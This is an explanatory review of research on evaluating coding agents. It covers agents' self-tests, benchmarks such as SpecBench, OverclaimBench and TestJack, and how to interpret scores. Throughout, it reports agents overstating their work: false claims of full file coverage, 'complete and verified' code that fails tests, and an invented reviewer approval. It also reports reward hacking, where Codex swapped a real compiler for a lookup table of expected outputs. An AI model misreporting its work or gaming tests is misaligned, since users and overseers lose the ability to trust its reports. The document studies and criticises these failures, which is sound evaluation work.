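It is also unclear which check fits a component library, because it has two kinds of user, the developer who imports it and the person who clicks on the finished page. The no-access agents' unit tests probably called the library's code much as a developer's program would, but did not test clicking. The agents that used the hidden tests checked clicking thoroughly but often neglected the developer.

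#### Does the term add anything?

A plainer description of the same observations is that the agent didn't test the library as a user would. The new term adds a claim about the cause, that the agents could have done suitable tests but lacked the inclination. Ma and colleagues point out that an agent that ran the hidden tests 114 times can plainly validate its work. But running a command somebody else wrote is much easier than writing good browser tests.

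Adding a sentence such as "test the table in a real browser" to the no-access instructions would help show whether the agents lacked initiative or ability. The problem would be initiative if they then found and fixed most of the missing behavior, and ability if they wrote browser tests that missed it. The study did not include this condition.

"Self-awareness" is also a poor term, since the experiment didn't measure what the agents knew about themselves. More usefully, Ma and colleagues ask in passing how much of an artifact's behavior the agent's own checks cover. Other researchers have started to measure this.

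### What agents' own tests catch

The simplest measurement is whether an agent runs its program before declaring it finished. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) had six models build the same task-management service from descriptions in five formats, with 15 trials per model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran a demo of its program in every trial, and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did.

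That large difference may not reflect initiative. Running a demo was part of the workflow in Canedo's experiment, so Sonnet may just have followed it. Some agents got stuck fixing compiler errors or stopped early, so a weak model might never have had a demo to run. The rate also doesn't measure whether the agents that ran a demo noticed anything wrong with it.

#### Passing self-tests on evolving features

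*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' own test results with the results of hidden tests. The benchmark has 73 tasks drawn from the histories of 53 software repositories. In each task, an agent builds a feature, then extends its own code in one or more later stages. The agent receives written requirements and the names its code must use, but never learns whether it passed the hidden tests. Ten agents attempted all 263 stages.

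In 73.8% of stages, the agent's last test run passed. Of those stages, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests for the new behavior, compared with 50.4% of all stages. So a passing self-test was almost no evidence that the agent had met the requirements.

The averages could have concealed a useful signal, because a stage is much harder to pass when the code from the previous stage is already wrong. But the result is similar when these cases are separated:

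| Previous stage | All stages that pass the hidden tests | Stages with a passing self-test that pass the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

In both rows, knowing that the agent's own tests passed improves the estimate by one or two percentage points.

Agents also usually dismissed failing tests. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failure, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. The agent checked this by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321 stages. Some of the dismissals were probably right, since 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing self-test passed the hidden tests.

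One reason for such weak results is that the same agent writes the code and the tests. Sion and April note that if the agent misreads a requirement, its code can pass its tests even though both are wrong. To see how often the requirements caused the failure, Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the code passed agent-written tests covering every requirement but failed the hidden tests. In 34 of them, the specification explicitly stated the first expectation that the code failed to meet.

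However, a single failing hidden test was enough to fail a stage, so an agent's own tests could check most of the behavior correctly and still count as misleading here.

#### Correct programs with incomplete tests

Sion and April found a different weakness in agents that did the work correctly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small Python services, five times each, and wrote its own tests. All 15 programs passed the hidden suites. To evaluate the agent's tests, the researchers ran them on faulty versions of the services, each with one of 46 deliberate mistakes.

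The agent's tests caught 85.1% of the mistakes on average. A verifier using the same model, but with no access to the agent's conversation, caught 95.4%. It wrote its first tests from the specification alone and added more after reading the code. Most of the 46 mistakes were easy for both to catch. Their results differed on only 12, and the verifier did better on 11 of those.

One service returned long lists of documents a page at a time, with a marker for the user's place in the list. The marker had to be tied to the user, so that it still worked after a new login. The agent implemented this correctly in every run but never tested it. If a later developer tied the marker to a single login, the agent's tests would still pass.

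The verifier's tests also failed some correct programs, because some tests required behavior that the specification left open or were wrong in other ways. Sion and April found a bug in their own test runner too. Even after they corrected for it, a rule that blocked release on any failing test would have stopped 8 of the 15 correct programs.

A passing self-test accompanied a correct program every time in the study of the three services, but about half the time in *FEATUREARC*. The three services were small and had precise specifications, so the agent would probably have succeeded without its tests. A passing self-test seems to be the most reliable evidence of a correct program on tasks where an agent rarely makes mistakes, which is also where the user needs that evidence least.

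### What the final messages claimed

Ma and colleagues compare three final messages from GPT's open runs with the code that the agent delivered.

In the first run, the message lists "selection/sort/sizing services" among the things the agent added, then reports 222 passes. Both statements are true, but the demo uses none of these services, so the tests don't check them. A reader who sees the two statements together would naturally assume that the services had been tested.

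The message from the third run is less defensible. In it, the agent announces an Angular "Table component library" and adds that the type checker and the Storybook build both succeeded. But the library lacks the code for selection, sorting and resizing, and neither check can detect missing features.

Ma and colleagues write that each of the three messages declares the library complete. That isn't quite right for the second run, which produced a single file, because its message, as quoted, describes a "reimplementation" and doesn't use the word "library". Still, a user who had asked for a library would be unlikely to guess from the message that there was none.

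An agent can overstate its work even when it delivers a real library. In its second no-access run, Claude reported that the implementation was "complete and verified", but the library failed 57 of the 222 tests.

The researchers chose these messages as examples, so we can't estimate a rate from them. The released session logs include all 18 final messages, and a reader could compare each one with the audit.

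In other studies, too, agents have run real checks and still made overstated claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that repaired a plugin and tested it with a mock client, a stand-in for the program that normally loads it. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. When the user tried it, the plugin hung as before.

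In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, some agents vouched for code they had never run. The paper lists nine final reports that the record contradicts, all of which claim completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its finished program worked on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted partial completion or failure.

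### How often agents misreport their work

Published rates of misleading reports range from almost none to more than half, mostly because researchers gave agents different tasks and counted misleading reports differently.

The highest figures come from OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models jobs such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. They asked each agent to review every file and report what it had covered. They then searched each run's log for text from each file, and counted a file as opened if the log contained even one line that appeared in no other file.

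Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed full coverage, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. In total, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading, which is about 55% of all runs.

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but they had warned the user.

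Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behavior. They therefore caution against applying their rates to agents' work in general.

Data from real users give lower figures, though the two main studies differ widely. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of misrepresenting success in around 2%. In one case, an agent falsely claimed that the agent responsible for reviewing its code had approved it.

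Both figures could be right. Yang and colleagues counted any unsupported claim, such as saying a list had "infinite scroll" when the user had to press a button to load more. Few people would call that severe. A typical report also contained about six claims that the researchers could judge, so a single unsupported claim could make a mostly accurate report count as unfaithful.

The lowest rates come from small tests. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) tested 14 combinations of model and agent software on a series of small repositories. Each repository had a proper solution, a shortcut that looked finished, and a hidden check. In 12 attempts, most combinations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. Codex and Gemini CLI, the command-line agents from OpenAI and Google, did so twice.

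Zero cases in 12 attempts is encouraging, but a true rate of 22% would still produce that result about one time in 20. The jobs were also small, and an agent that can finish a job in a few minutes has little to gain from pretending. Smyth and colleagues suggest that as a task becomes more tedious, doing the work takes more effort while claiming to have done it stays easy.

| Study | What the researchers examined | What they counted | Rate |
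|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | 1,140 long file reviews | A false claim of full coverage, or silence about a gap | 80.4% of incomplete reviews, about 55% of all |
| Yang and colleagues | 435 reports from real sessions | At least one false or unsupported claim | 37.2% of reports |
| Transluce | 8,600 real sessions | Severe misrepresentation of success | About 2% of sessions |
| Parikh | 12 small jobs for each of 14 configurations | Taking a shortcut and reporting the job as done | None for most configurations |

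The rate of false success claims can vary greatly with the denominator. Suppose 100 agents attempt a task, 10 fail, and 8 of those 10 claim success. The rate is 80% of failures but 8% of attempts. The first number is relevant to a user who knows the job is incomplete, while a user who has just received a report needs the second.

None of these rates applies directly to the table libraries. An agent whose message lists a service that no code calls has described its actions accurately, so a check that only compares the message with the agent's log of edits would find nothing false.

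### Integrity or competence

Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for the runs in which the demo bypassed the library. The agent may have known that the demo was supposed to use the library and written a private copy anyway, which would be a failure of integrity. Or it may not have recognized that bypassing the library was a problem, which would be a failure of competence.

They lean toward blaming a lack of integrity rather than competence, since a capable model should know that a component library's demo normally imports the library. One agent also wrote in its working notes of wanting to "match the validation surface". Their evidence for a lack of competence is that the agents' final messages describe a complete library, as if the agents couldn't see what was missing.

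The evidence doesn't show whether the agents hid the gap or overlooked it. Their final messages describe a complete library, as they would in either case. The notes don't settle the question either, because Claude planned for a "minimum implementation" in a run where its demo used the library throughout. The agents probably knew how to connect a demo to a library, since they did so for grid navigation, but they could still have overlooked the other three subsystems.

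#### What reasoning summaries can show

The model providers encrypt the raw reasoning, so Ma and colleagues worked from summaries, stated intentions and the agents' actions. A summary can show that a plan was in the text at a certain point, such as before the agent wrote any code. When the agent then acts on the plan, as GPT did in its third open run, the summary is reasonable evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

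The absence of a mention is much weaker evidence. Ma and colleagues say that five of the six no-access runs never deliberated about browser-style testing, but the evidence is only that no readable text from those runs mentions it, and a summary might have left it out. The raw reasoning would help but might not answer the question. Smyth and colleagues note from earlier research that a model's explanation can omit what drove its answer.

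#### A possible cause in training

A third explanation is goal misgeneralization, which requires neither deceit nor lack of skill. Smyth and colleagues suggest that during training, models may nearly always have done the work they reported. Training would then have rewarded claiming to have done the work as much as doing it, so a model could have learned to make the claim rather than do the work. The difference would appear only later, on longer jobs.

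Smyth and colleagues also suggest that graders may give better marks to confident reports when they can't tell whether the reports are accurate. OpenAI has blamed false claims by o3, one of its earlier models, on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. Smyth and colleagues present both this explanation and the more innocent one as possibilities, and neither has been tested directly.

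A small change to the table task could help distinguish an oversight from a false report. The instructions could require the agent's final message to name the line where the demo imports each library service. An agent that had overlooked the problem would discover it while listing the lines, and could then fix or disclose it. If the agent instead named a line that didn't exist, a quick search of the source would show that the report was false.

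## What additional tests catch and miss

An evaluator who can't rely on an agent's own tests or its final message can write more tests, and these catch a lot of faulty work. Yao and colleagues generated tests that rejected about a third of the submissions that had passed the official tests of five coding benchmarks. But additional tests that run through the same demo can't reveal that the library is missing.

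### Held-out tests that combine features

*SpecBench*, a benchmark from the company Weco AI (a different paper has the same name), has 30 programs for agents to build. Their reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for the data format JSON to about 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel. For each program, the agent receives a written specification, some starter code and visible tests that it can run while it works.

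Each visible test checks one feature. In the database task, for example, separate tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups. The held-out tests combine these features, as in a single query that joins, groups and filters. According to the specification, users will combine features, so in principle the held-out tests add no new requirements. A reference solution for each task passes both suites. On average, a task has 59 visible tests and 93 held-out tests.

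The benchmark's main measure is the gap between the two scores:

Δ = s_val − s_test

Here s_val is the share of visible tests that a program passes, s_test is the share of held-out tests it passes, and the gap is s_val minus s_test. Sion and April's evaluation gap instead compares how many programs pass each suite in full. One database program passed all the visible tests but 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 points. It had separate code for each feature, and the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join.

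The experiments covered about 2,000 runs with three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and the open-source OpenCode, which the researchers ran with several models. In each run, one of three search programs repeatedly prompted the agent for a new version and selected which version to develop further. AIDE explores several branches, Linear always continues from the latest version, and Autoresearch keeps the version with the best visible score.

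Nearly all combinations scored close to 100% on the visible tests. Claude Code's gap was about 43–48 points with each search program. The choice of search program mattered more for the other two agents. Codex had its largest gap with Autoresearch, and OpenCode had its largest with AIDE. Models that scored lower on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, tended to have larger gaps.

Larger tasks also had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution, or about 50 points from the JSON parser to the kernel. But size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so a team can't predict much about a particular run from the size of the task.

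#### Longer searches

Giving the agents more steps didn't close the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and the 90th-percentile gap often grew.

The gap between visible and held-out test scores can grow even as programs improve. If an early version passes 20% of the visible tests and 15% of the held-out tests, and a later version passes 100% and 60%, the gap rises from 5 to 40 points, although the later program is much better. A program that does nothing has a gap of zero, and *SpecBench* reports zero gaps for C compilers that didn't work. The gap is therefore hard to interpret without the held-out score.

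In one case, the search clearly did harm. Codex had written a genuine C compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Codex later ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. The new "compiler" looked up each program and produced the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out tests. AIDE selected it over the genuine compiler because AIDE ranks versions by visible score.

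### Does the gap measure reward hacking?

*SpecBench* calls Δ the "reward hacking gap" and treats any positive value as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests. The lookup table is certainly an example of gaming, but the claim is doubtful for most of the other runs because ordinary bugs also produce a gap.

If each feature of a program works 90% of the time, independently of the others, tests of single features pass 90% of the time and tests that need three features pass 0.9³ of the time, or about 73%. This produces a 17-point gap without any gaming of the tests. The model can't explain gaps of 43–48 points for Claude Code, because Claude Code's visible scores were nearly perfect, and even features that work 98% of the time would produce a gap of only about 4 points. But features can also work perfectly in isolation and fail together, as in the database program with the 65-point gap.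 According to the paper, that failure was not deliberate. When the researchers inspected the generated programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare and that failures to combine features or handle unusual cases were much more common.

Adding combined tests to the visible suite cut the gap for the database from 35 points to 9. (The database task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth 9 points.) For the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points. On several other tasks it barely moved, probably because the combinations were hard to implement. If the agents had merely been neglecting whatever the visible tests left out, the added tests should have closed most of the gap on these tasks too.

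The best evidence against the label is Claude's C Compiler, whose developers never used the visible *SpecBench* tests for C compilers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 186,000-line program under human supervision, using a large collection of test programs from GCC. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible *SpecBench* tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of the gap came from held-out tests that check whether a compiler rejects invalid code, such as a call that passes three numbers to a function that takes two.

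*SpecBench* counts this result as reward hacking too, on the grounds that the GCC programs were all valid and so the compiler was optimized for an incomplete suite. That may be right, but the compiler can't have been built to game visible tests it had never run. Its gap shows that the held-out tests cover something the visible tests don't.

A control group of agents that wrote the same programs from the specification alone would help separate these effects. The researchers could run both test suites on the results. The held-out scores would matter more than the gap between visible and held-out scores. If access to the visible tests raised the visible score by 40 points and the held-out score by 10, the gap would widen by 30 points, but users would still get better programs.

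Δ is a good measure of how far a visible score overstates a program's performance on broader tests, but it can't show why the agent fell short.

### Writing new tests for each submission

A held-out suite is usually complete before any agent starts work, so its authors have to guess where agents will go wrong. TestJack, the system that Yao and colleagues built, writes new tests after examining a submission that has already passed. It uses two language-model agents, an auditor and a reviewer:

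1. The auditor sets up three copies of the software project. One contains the submission, one contains the reference solution, and one has no changes. An official test that passes on the unchanged copy gives no evidence that the submission works.
2. The auditor splits the task description into individual requirements. For each one, it notes whether the official tests check it and whether the submission implements it.
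3. It looks for likely faults, such as code that the official tests never run or values copied from the expected results.
4. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that must fail on the submission and pass on the reference solution.
5. The reviewer compares each new test with the task description and rejects any test that demands something the user didn't request.

If at least one approved test fails on the submission, TestJack refutes it, meaning that the submission no longer counts as a success. Yao and colleagues call such a test a witness test. For a project R, a reference solution G and a submission s, a witness test t must meet three conditions:

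- t checks a requirement of the task;
- t(R[G]) = pass;
- t(R[s]) = fail.

A witness test for the bug at width 2 in `textkit` could shorten "hello" to that width and check the length of the result. A test that requires the reference solution's "bad width" message wouldn't qualify, because the user never asked for that message.

The first two conditions guard against different mistakes. A language model that writes tests from the description alone may get an expected answer wrong, and running the test on the reference solution catches many of these errors. If the model instead looked for any difference from the reference solution, it would penalize solutions for harmless choices.

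In one real case, the task was to fix how Open Library, an online book catalog, moves readers' notes from one record to another. The function had to count the notes it couldn't move because of a conflict. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that reported one failure however many conflicts there were, and the official test contained only one conflict. TestJack generated a witness test that varied the number of conflicts. Yao and colleagues don't claim that the model was gaming the test, partly because the task description mentions "one failure" in an example.

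### What TestJack found

Yao and colleagues collected 8,862 attempts by versions of Claude Opus, GPT and Gemini at tasks from five benchmarks. They ran TestJack on every attempt that had passed.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that passed the official tests | 4,487 / 8,862 | 50.6% |
| Passing attempts that TestJack refuted | 1,545 / 4,487 | 34.4% |
| Attempts that still counted as successes | (4,487 − 1,545) / 8,862 | 33.2% |

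The share of refuted passes varied from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, where only 28 passing attempts were available. DeepSWE accounted for 1,240 of the 1,545 refutations, so the overall figure mostly reflects that benchmark. TestJack examines only passing attempts, so it can't restore a correct submission that an official test wrongly failed, and its corrections can only lower a score.

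#### A stub behind a tested surface

The auditor's instructions list suspicious patterns, and one, the "stub-with-tested-veneer", closely resembles the missing table libraries. In such a submission, the parts that the tests call work, but other requested parts are missing or do nothing. To find one, the auditor lists every function, option and behavior that the task description names, then checks that each exists and works.

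A submission for Navidrome, a music server, fits this description, although Yao and colleagues discuss it only as a case of missing tests. The task was to track each album's image files, and the task description explicitly required a new database column for their locations. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that found the images and added a matching field to the program's album record, but it never created the column, so the server had nowhere to store the locations.

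The only official test that counted toward the score checked whether a folder scan found `cover.jpg`, which doesn't require a database. TestJack's witness test set up a temporary database with the program's own setup code and looked for the column. The reference solution passed it and the submission failed. Some of the project's existing tests would also have failed with a message about the missing column, but the benchmark didn't run them.

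#### Sharing witness tests

Fully auditing every submission takes a lot of resources, so Yao and colleagues also tried a version that needs fewer by reusing each witness test on other submissions for the same task. An agent first compares the task description with the official tests and writes tests for any obvious omissions. TestJack then picks a remaining submission at random, audits it, and runs any resulting witness tests on all the others. It does this up to three times per task.

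One DeepSWE task was to add a new way to store cookies to httpx, a Python library for making web requests. Forty-two submissions had passed the official tests. The agent's first tests refuted 11 of them. Audits of three of the remaining 31 produced four witness tests, which refuted 13 submissions in total. One of these tests caught a submission that sent certain cookies over secure WebSocket connections, although the description allowed them only over HTTPS.

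Across three benchmarks, the cheaper version of the audit found 72.4% of the submissions that the full audit had refuted, at 15.4% of the cost. It found most of these by looking at actual submissions, while the tests that the agent wrote from the task alone found only 13.4%. This is a good reason not to expect too much from improving a benchmark's tests once.

But the two versions disagreed about many submissions. The full audit refuted 1,265 and the cheaper version refuted 1,863, with only about 916 in common, so the cheaper version refuted nearly 950 that the full audit had accepted. Yao and colleagues attribute this mainly to ambiguous task descriptions. They also argue that sharing tests between submissions is sound, since a valid witness test for one submission is valid for all submissions to the same task. If they are right about sharing, the full audit missed hundreds of faulty submissions.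 If not, the reviewer approved tests that were too demanding, and its decisions in the full audit are somewhat doubtful too.

### How far to trust a refutation

Anyone can rerun a witness test on the submission and the reference solution and see the same result. The judgment that the task requires the tested behavior is less certain, because a language model made it. That model, GPT-5.5, was also one of the models whose work was audited. Yao and colleagues don't report having people check a sample of the 1,545 refutations, so we don't know how often a careful reader would overrule the model.

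To limit this problem, the reviewer is instructed to treat the task description as the only authority on what the program should do and not to infer requirements from the reference solution. For example, a test can't depend on exact error messages unless the task or the project's established behavior requires them.

Ambiguous task descriptions are still difficult to test. One DeepSWE task involving a window that displays a growing log required a flag called `is_following_end` but didn't fully define it. With automatic scrolling switched off, the flag could reasonably be true when the user is at the end of the log, or it could always be false. The reference solution used the second reading and all 30 audited submissions used the first, so a test based on the reference failed them all.

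If the description never states a requirement and most of the models with passing submissions didn't implement it, TestJack attributes the failure to the description and doesn't refute any submission. Under this rule, the 30 submissions were not refuted. But the rule can also miss a real fault that many models share, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. Agents may understand an unstated requirement and skip it because no test checks for it.

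TestJack discards any test that fails on the reference solution, so if the reference lacks something the user requested, TestJack also discards legitimate tests of that requirement. A new project may have no reference solution at all.

#### Contest programs with many correct solutions

*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) avoided depending on a single reference. The study used AtCoder, a programming contest site that judges programs with hidden tests. For each of 106 problems, Codex received the statement and one correct solution, and wrote up to 50 test inputs. The researchers then ran these inputs on 20,375 human submissions that AtCoder had accepted.

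The researchers confirmed bugs in 589 of the submissions, or 2.9%. When they added the tests of four other agents, the total rose to 906, or 4.4%. They took the majority answer of eight accepted solutions as the correct output, and used simple brute-force programs to settle disputes. A separate checker for each problem tested whether each input obeyed the rules in the problem statement, and the researchers dropped 1,094 suspected submissions that had failed only on illegal inputs. People later reviewed 203 of the findings and overturned none.

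Agreement among eight accepted solutions wasn't always enough to show that a program was buggy. The researchers withdrew 125 of Codex's findings, nearly all on one problem, after a larger group of accepted solutions agreed with the supposedly buggy programs. TestJack has only one reference solution per task, so it doesn't allow this check.

The 2.9% rate is a minimum for the sample, not an estimate for the whole site. It isn't comparable with TestJack's 34.4% because contest problems are small and precise, and each problem in the study has only one correct output for each input. The official tests also caught 1,136 faulty submissions that Codex's tests missed.

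### Testing by real use

Another way to test a program is to use it for its intended job. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, had Claude Code rewrite ten standard Linux programs from their documentation. One of them was `make`, which developers use to build software from a file of instructions. The new version passed all the agent-written tests and went through more than 20 rounds of review by an agent that hadn't written the code, but it could build little more than a simple C program.

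The researchers then used the new program to build the Linux kernel in three configurations and 17 other software packages, including the PostgreSQL database and the video tool FFmpeg. The builds exposed many missing or incomplete features, which took about another week to fix. The agents had derived the program and its tests from the same documentation, whereas the people who wrote PostgreSQL's build instructions had no connection to the program.

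The rewritten version of `less`, a program that displays text one screen at a time, accepted eleven command-line options but ignored them, much as a stub would. At that stage, it passed 1,217 of its 1,221 tests. Some tests checked only that the program accepted an option, not that the option had any effect.

Agents reviewing code also missed real faults and reported false ones. In the text-search program `grep`, four reviews failed to catch a missing option. Another review reported a fault in correct code, an agent changed the code, and the next review had the change reversed. TestJack requires every refutation to include a runnable test, which is a sensible protection against false reports.

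Shafique and colleagues also used fuzz testing, which feeds a program large amounts of random input to see whether it crashes or hangs. The finished AI rewrites were usually as reliable as the human-written originals, and often more so. But fuzz testing can't detect a missing feature, because a program that ignores an option may never crash.

Testing a program through real use also has limits. A build exercises only the features that the package needs, and a failed build may take hours to trace to its cause. This kind of testing also requires existing projects that depend on the program, and a new company library may have none, while `make` has thousands.

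### What these methods would do with a dead library

A held-out test like those in *SpecBench*, written for the Angular table, might sort by one column, select a row and then resize another column. If the tests ran through the agent's own demo, GPT's single file with no library could pass every visible and held-out test, leaving no gap between the two scores.

Running the same tests through a new demo that imports the library would expose a missing library and could expose a faulty one. However, a working library that the original demo never uses would score as well as one it does use.

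TestJack might do better because it starts from the task description instead of the page. Its list of requirements would include the reusable library, and its coverage measurements would show that the tests never run the unused library's code, so the auditor would have a good chance of noticing the problem. But the auditor needs a witness test to refute the submission, and that would be difficult for this task because the only reference solution in the study by Ma and colleagues was the React original, which can't run tests of an Angular service, and because each agent chose its own service names.

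Even with an Angular reference solution and fixed names, TestJack couldn't refute a submission whose library works but is never used by the demo. The auditor could write a test that searches the demo's source for an import, but the reviewer is instructed to reject tests that match source text. Without an approved test, TestJack could only describe the unused code in its written report.

An evaluator still needs the source audit or the no-op ablation to catch that kind of library. The table below compares the methods as an evaluator might apply them to a requested library. In the last column, "replay" means running the same finished tests again.

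| Method | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses | Is the verdict deterministic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source audit | The source code and a rule for each subsystem | Absent libraries and dead libraries | Faulty behavior, and calls whose results the demo ignores | Yes |
| No-op ablation | A library method to disable, and tests to rerun | Library code that the tests don't depend on | Absent libraries, and faults in unused code | Yes, apart from unreliable tests |
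| Held-out tests through the agent's demo | A second test suite | Memorized answers, and features that fail in combination | Absent libraries and dead libraries | On replay, apart from unreliable tests |
| Direct tests from a new program | A known interface, or code to adapt to it | Absent libraries and faulty ones | Dead libraries that work | On replay, apart from unreliable tests |
| Witness tests (Yao and colleagues) | A task description, a reference solution and a language model | Violations of requirements in a particular submission | Dead libraries that work, and requirements that the reference doesn't meet | On replay, but another audit may produce different tests |
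| Agent-written contest tests (Xie and colleagues) | Several accepted solutions and a checker for inputs | Wrong answers and crashes on legal inputs | How the programmer organized the code | On replay, but another agent may write different tests |
| Real use (Shafique and colleagues) | Existing projects that need the software | Missing features that matter in practice | Features that those projects don't use, and dead libraries that work | Usually, for the same projects and versions |

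Direct tests and a source audit work well together for checking a requested library. Neither needs a reference solution, although somebody has to know what the library should do. Witness tests are more useful for detailed requirements that the direct tests might not cover, such as the width limit in `textkit`.

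## How to read a coding agent's benchmark score

A pass rate shows only what share of a specific set of checks one delivery passed in one setup. In GPT's second open run, for example, the agent's own demo passed 221 of 222 browser tests. Most readers want to know things like whether they can use the library or which agent to choose, which requires evidence beyond the score.

| What a reader concludes | What evidence would support it |
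|---|---|
| This delivery met these checks | A complete run of the tests |
| It also behaves correctly in untested cases | Held-out tests, or witness tests written for this delivery |
| The requested library exists | A source audit, or an attempt to import the library |
| Other programs can reuse it | A fresh program that imports the library and works |
| A maintainer would accept the code | Reviews by maintainers who don't know who wrote it, with human code for comparison |
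| One agent is better than another | Repeated runs on the same tasks, with the same access to tests |

Even the pass count in the first row needs checking, because a test run that stops early can inflate it without anyone noticing. Ma and colleagues confirmed that every scoring run was complete before they counted passes.

### Comparing agents

A small difference between two agents' scores can depend on a single hidden test. In *Zero2Repo*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents a product description, a fixed interface and an empty folder, and asked for a complete software project. A task counts as solved only if every hidden test passes. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex, came first with 15 of 17 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5, running in OpenCode, came second with 14.

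Both failed the same two tasks. They differed only on a program that detects patterns in prose, where Claude passed 387 of 388 tests. First place therefore depended on one test out of the benchmark's 5,791, in a single run.

The ranking also depends on how the evaluator combines the tests. When GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenCode instead of Codex, it solved only 12 tasks, two fewer than Claude Opus 5.5 did in OpenCode. But judging by the published percentages, the two failed almost the same number of tests, about 20 for GPT-6 Astra and 21 for Claude. Counting solved tasks makes sense if one broken rule makes a program useless. If a user could easily fix the last few faults, it makes more sense to count tests.

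GPT-6 Astra's drop from 15 tasks to 12 might come from the change of agent software or from ordinary variation between runs. *Zero2Repo* counted one run per task, so nobody can tell which. A claim that one model beats another should at least name the agent software each model ran in.

### Two runs and two rankings

The Microsoft study includes a pair of runs whose order reverses once library delivery counts.

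| | GPT, second open run | Claude, third no-access run |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 221 of 222 (99.5%) | 189 of 222 (85.1%) |
| Subsystems in a library | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Score if a library is required | 0% | 85.1% |
| Average of the two percentages | 49.8% | 92.6% |

The third row uses a gate, a requirement that a delivery must meet before its other results count:

gated score = g × (tests passed / 222)

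Here g is 1 if the library has code for all four subsystems, and 0 otherwise. A gate fits this task because the user asked for a library, and a user who needs to import the sorting code gains nothing from another 32 passing tests on a page.

The average also puts Claude's run ahead, but it doesn't show what went wrong in GPT's. GPT's 49.8% could be mistaken for the score of a half-finished library. A delivery that had library code for all four subsystems but failed every test would score almost the same, 50%, even though the two deliveries failed in different ways.

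The order also depends on the weights. If the tests count for more than about 87% of the total, GPT's run is ahead again. An evaluator who added an audit to an established test score might well give the audit a weight of only 10%, and then the file with no library would score 89.6% and the library 86.6%.

A gated score, however, doesn't show how much of the library is missing. Claude's third open run, whose library lacked only the code for column widths, would score zero, the same as the run that had no library. The evaluator also has to decide what the gate requires, and that choice affects the results. Among the twelve runs with access to the tests, three fail a gate that requires library code in every subsystem, and seven fail one that also requires the demo to use that code. Publishing the test score and the audit beside the gated score preserves this information.

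#### Different programs produced the two scores

GPT's score of 221 is for a page that the agent wrote, while Claude's 189 is for a library inside demo code that the researchers wrote. Using the researchers' demo code may add some error, but too little to close the gap between the scores.

The researchers' demo code also makes 189 the more useful number for someone who wants a library, because it measures what happens when another program imports the library. GPT's delivery contained nothing to import, so scoring it the same way would reverse the ranking without any gate.

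This comparison ranks the two deliveries, not the agents, because GPT could run the tests while it worked and Claude couldn't. In its runs without access to the tests, GPT also delivered libraries with code for all four subsystems.

### When the tests are wrong

Unlike the tests discussed so far, the tests in many benchmarks are flawed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of coding tasks taken from the history of real software projects. The pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken.

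An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken (27.4%). In the other, five software engineers examined each task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%).

Some of the tests were too strict. In one task, the instructions asked for a line starting with one space, but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed. Other tests were so weak that incomplete solutions passed. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review, so the two reviews differed considerably on how often incomplete solutions pass.

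The estimate could be too low, because the other 445 tasks went through only the automated filter. OpenAI also competes on this benchmark, which is a good reason for someone outside the company to repeat the audit.

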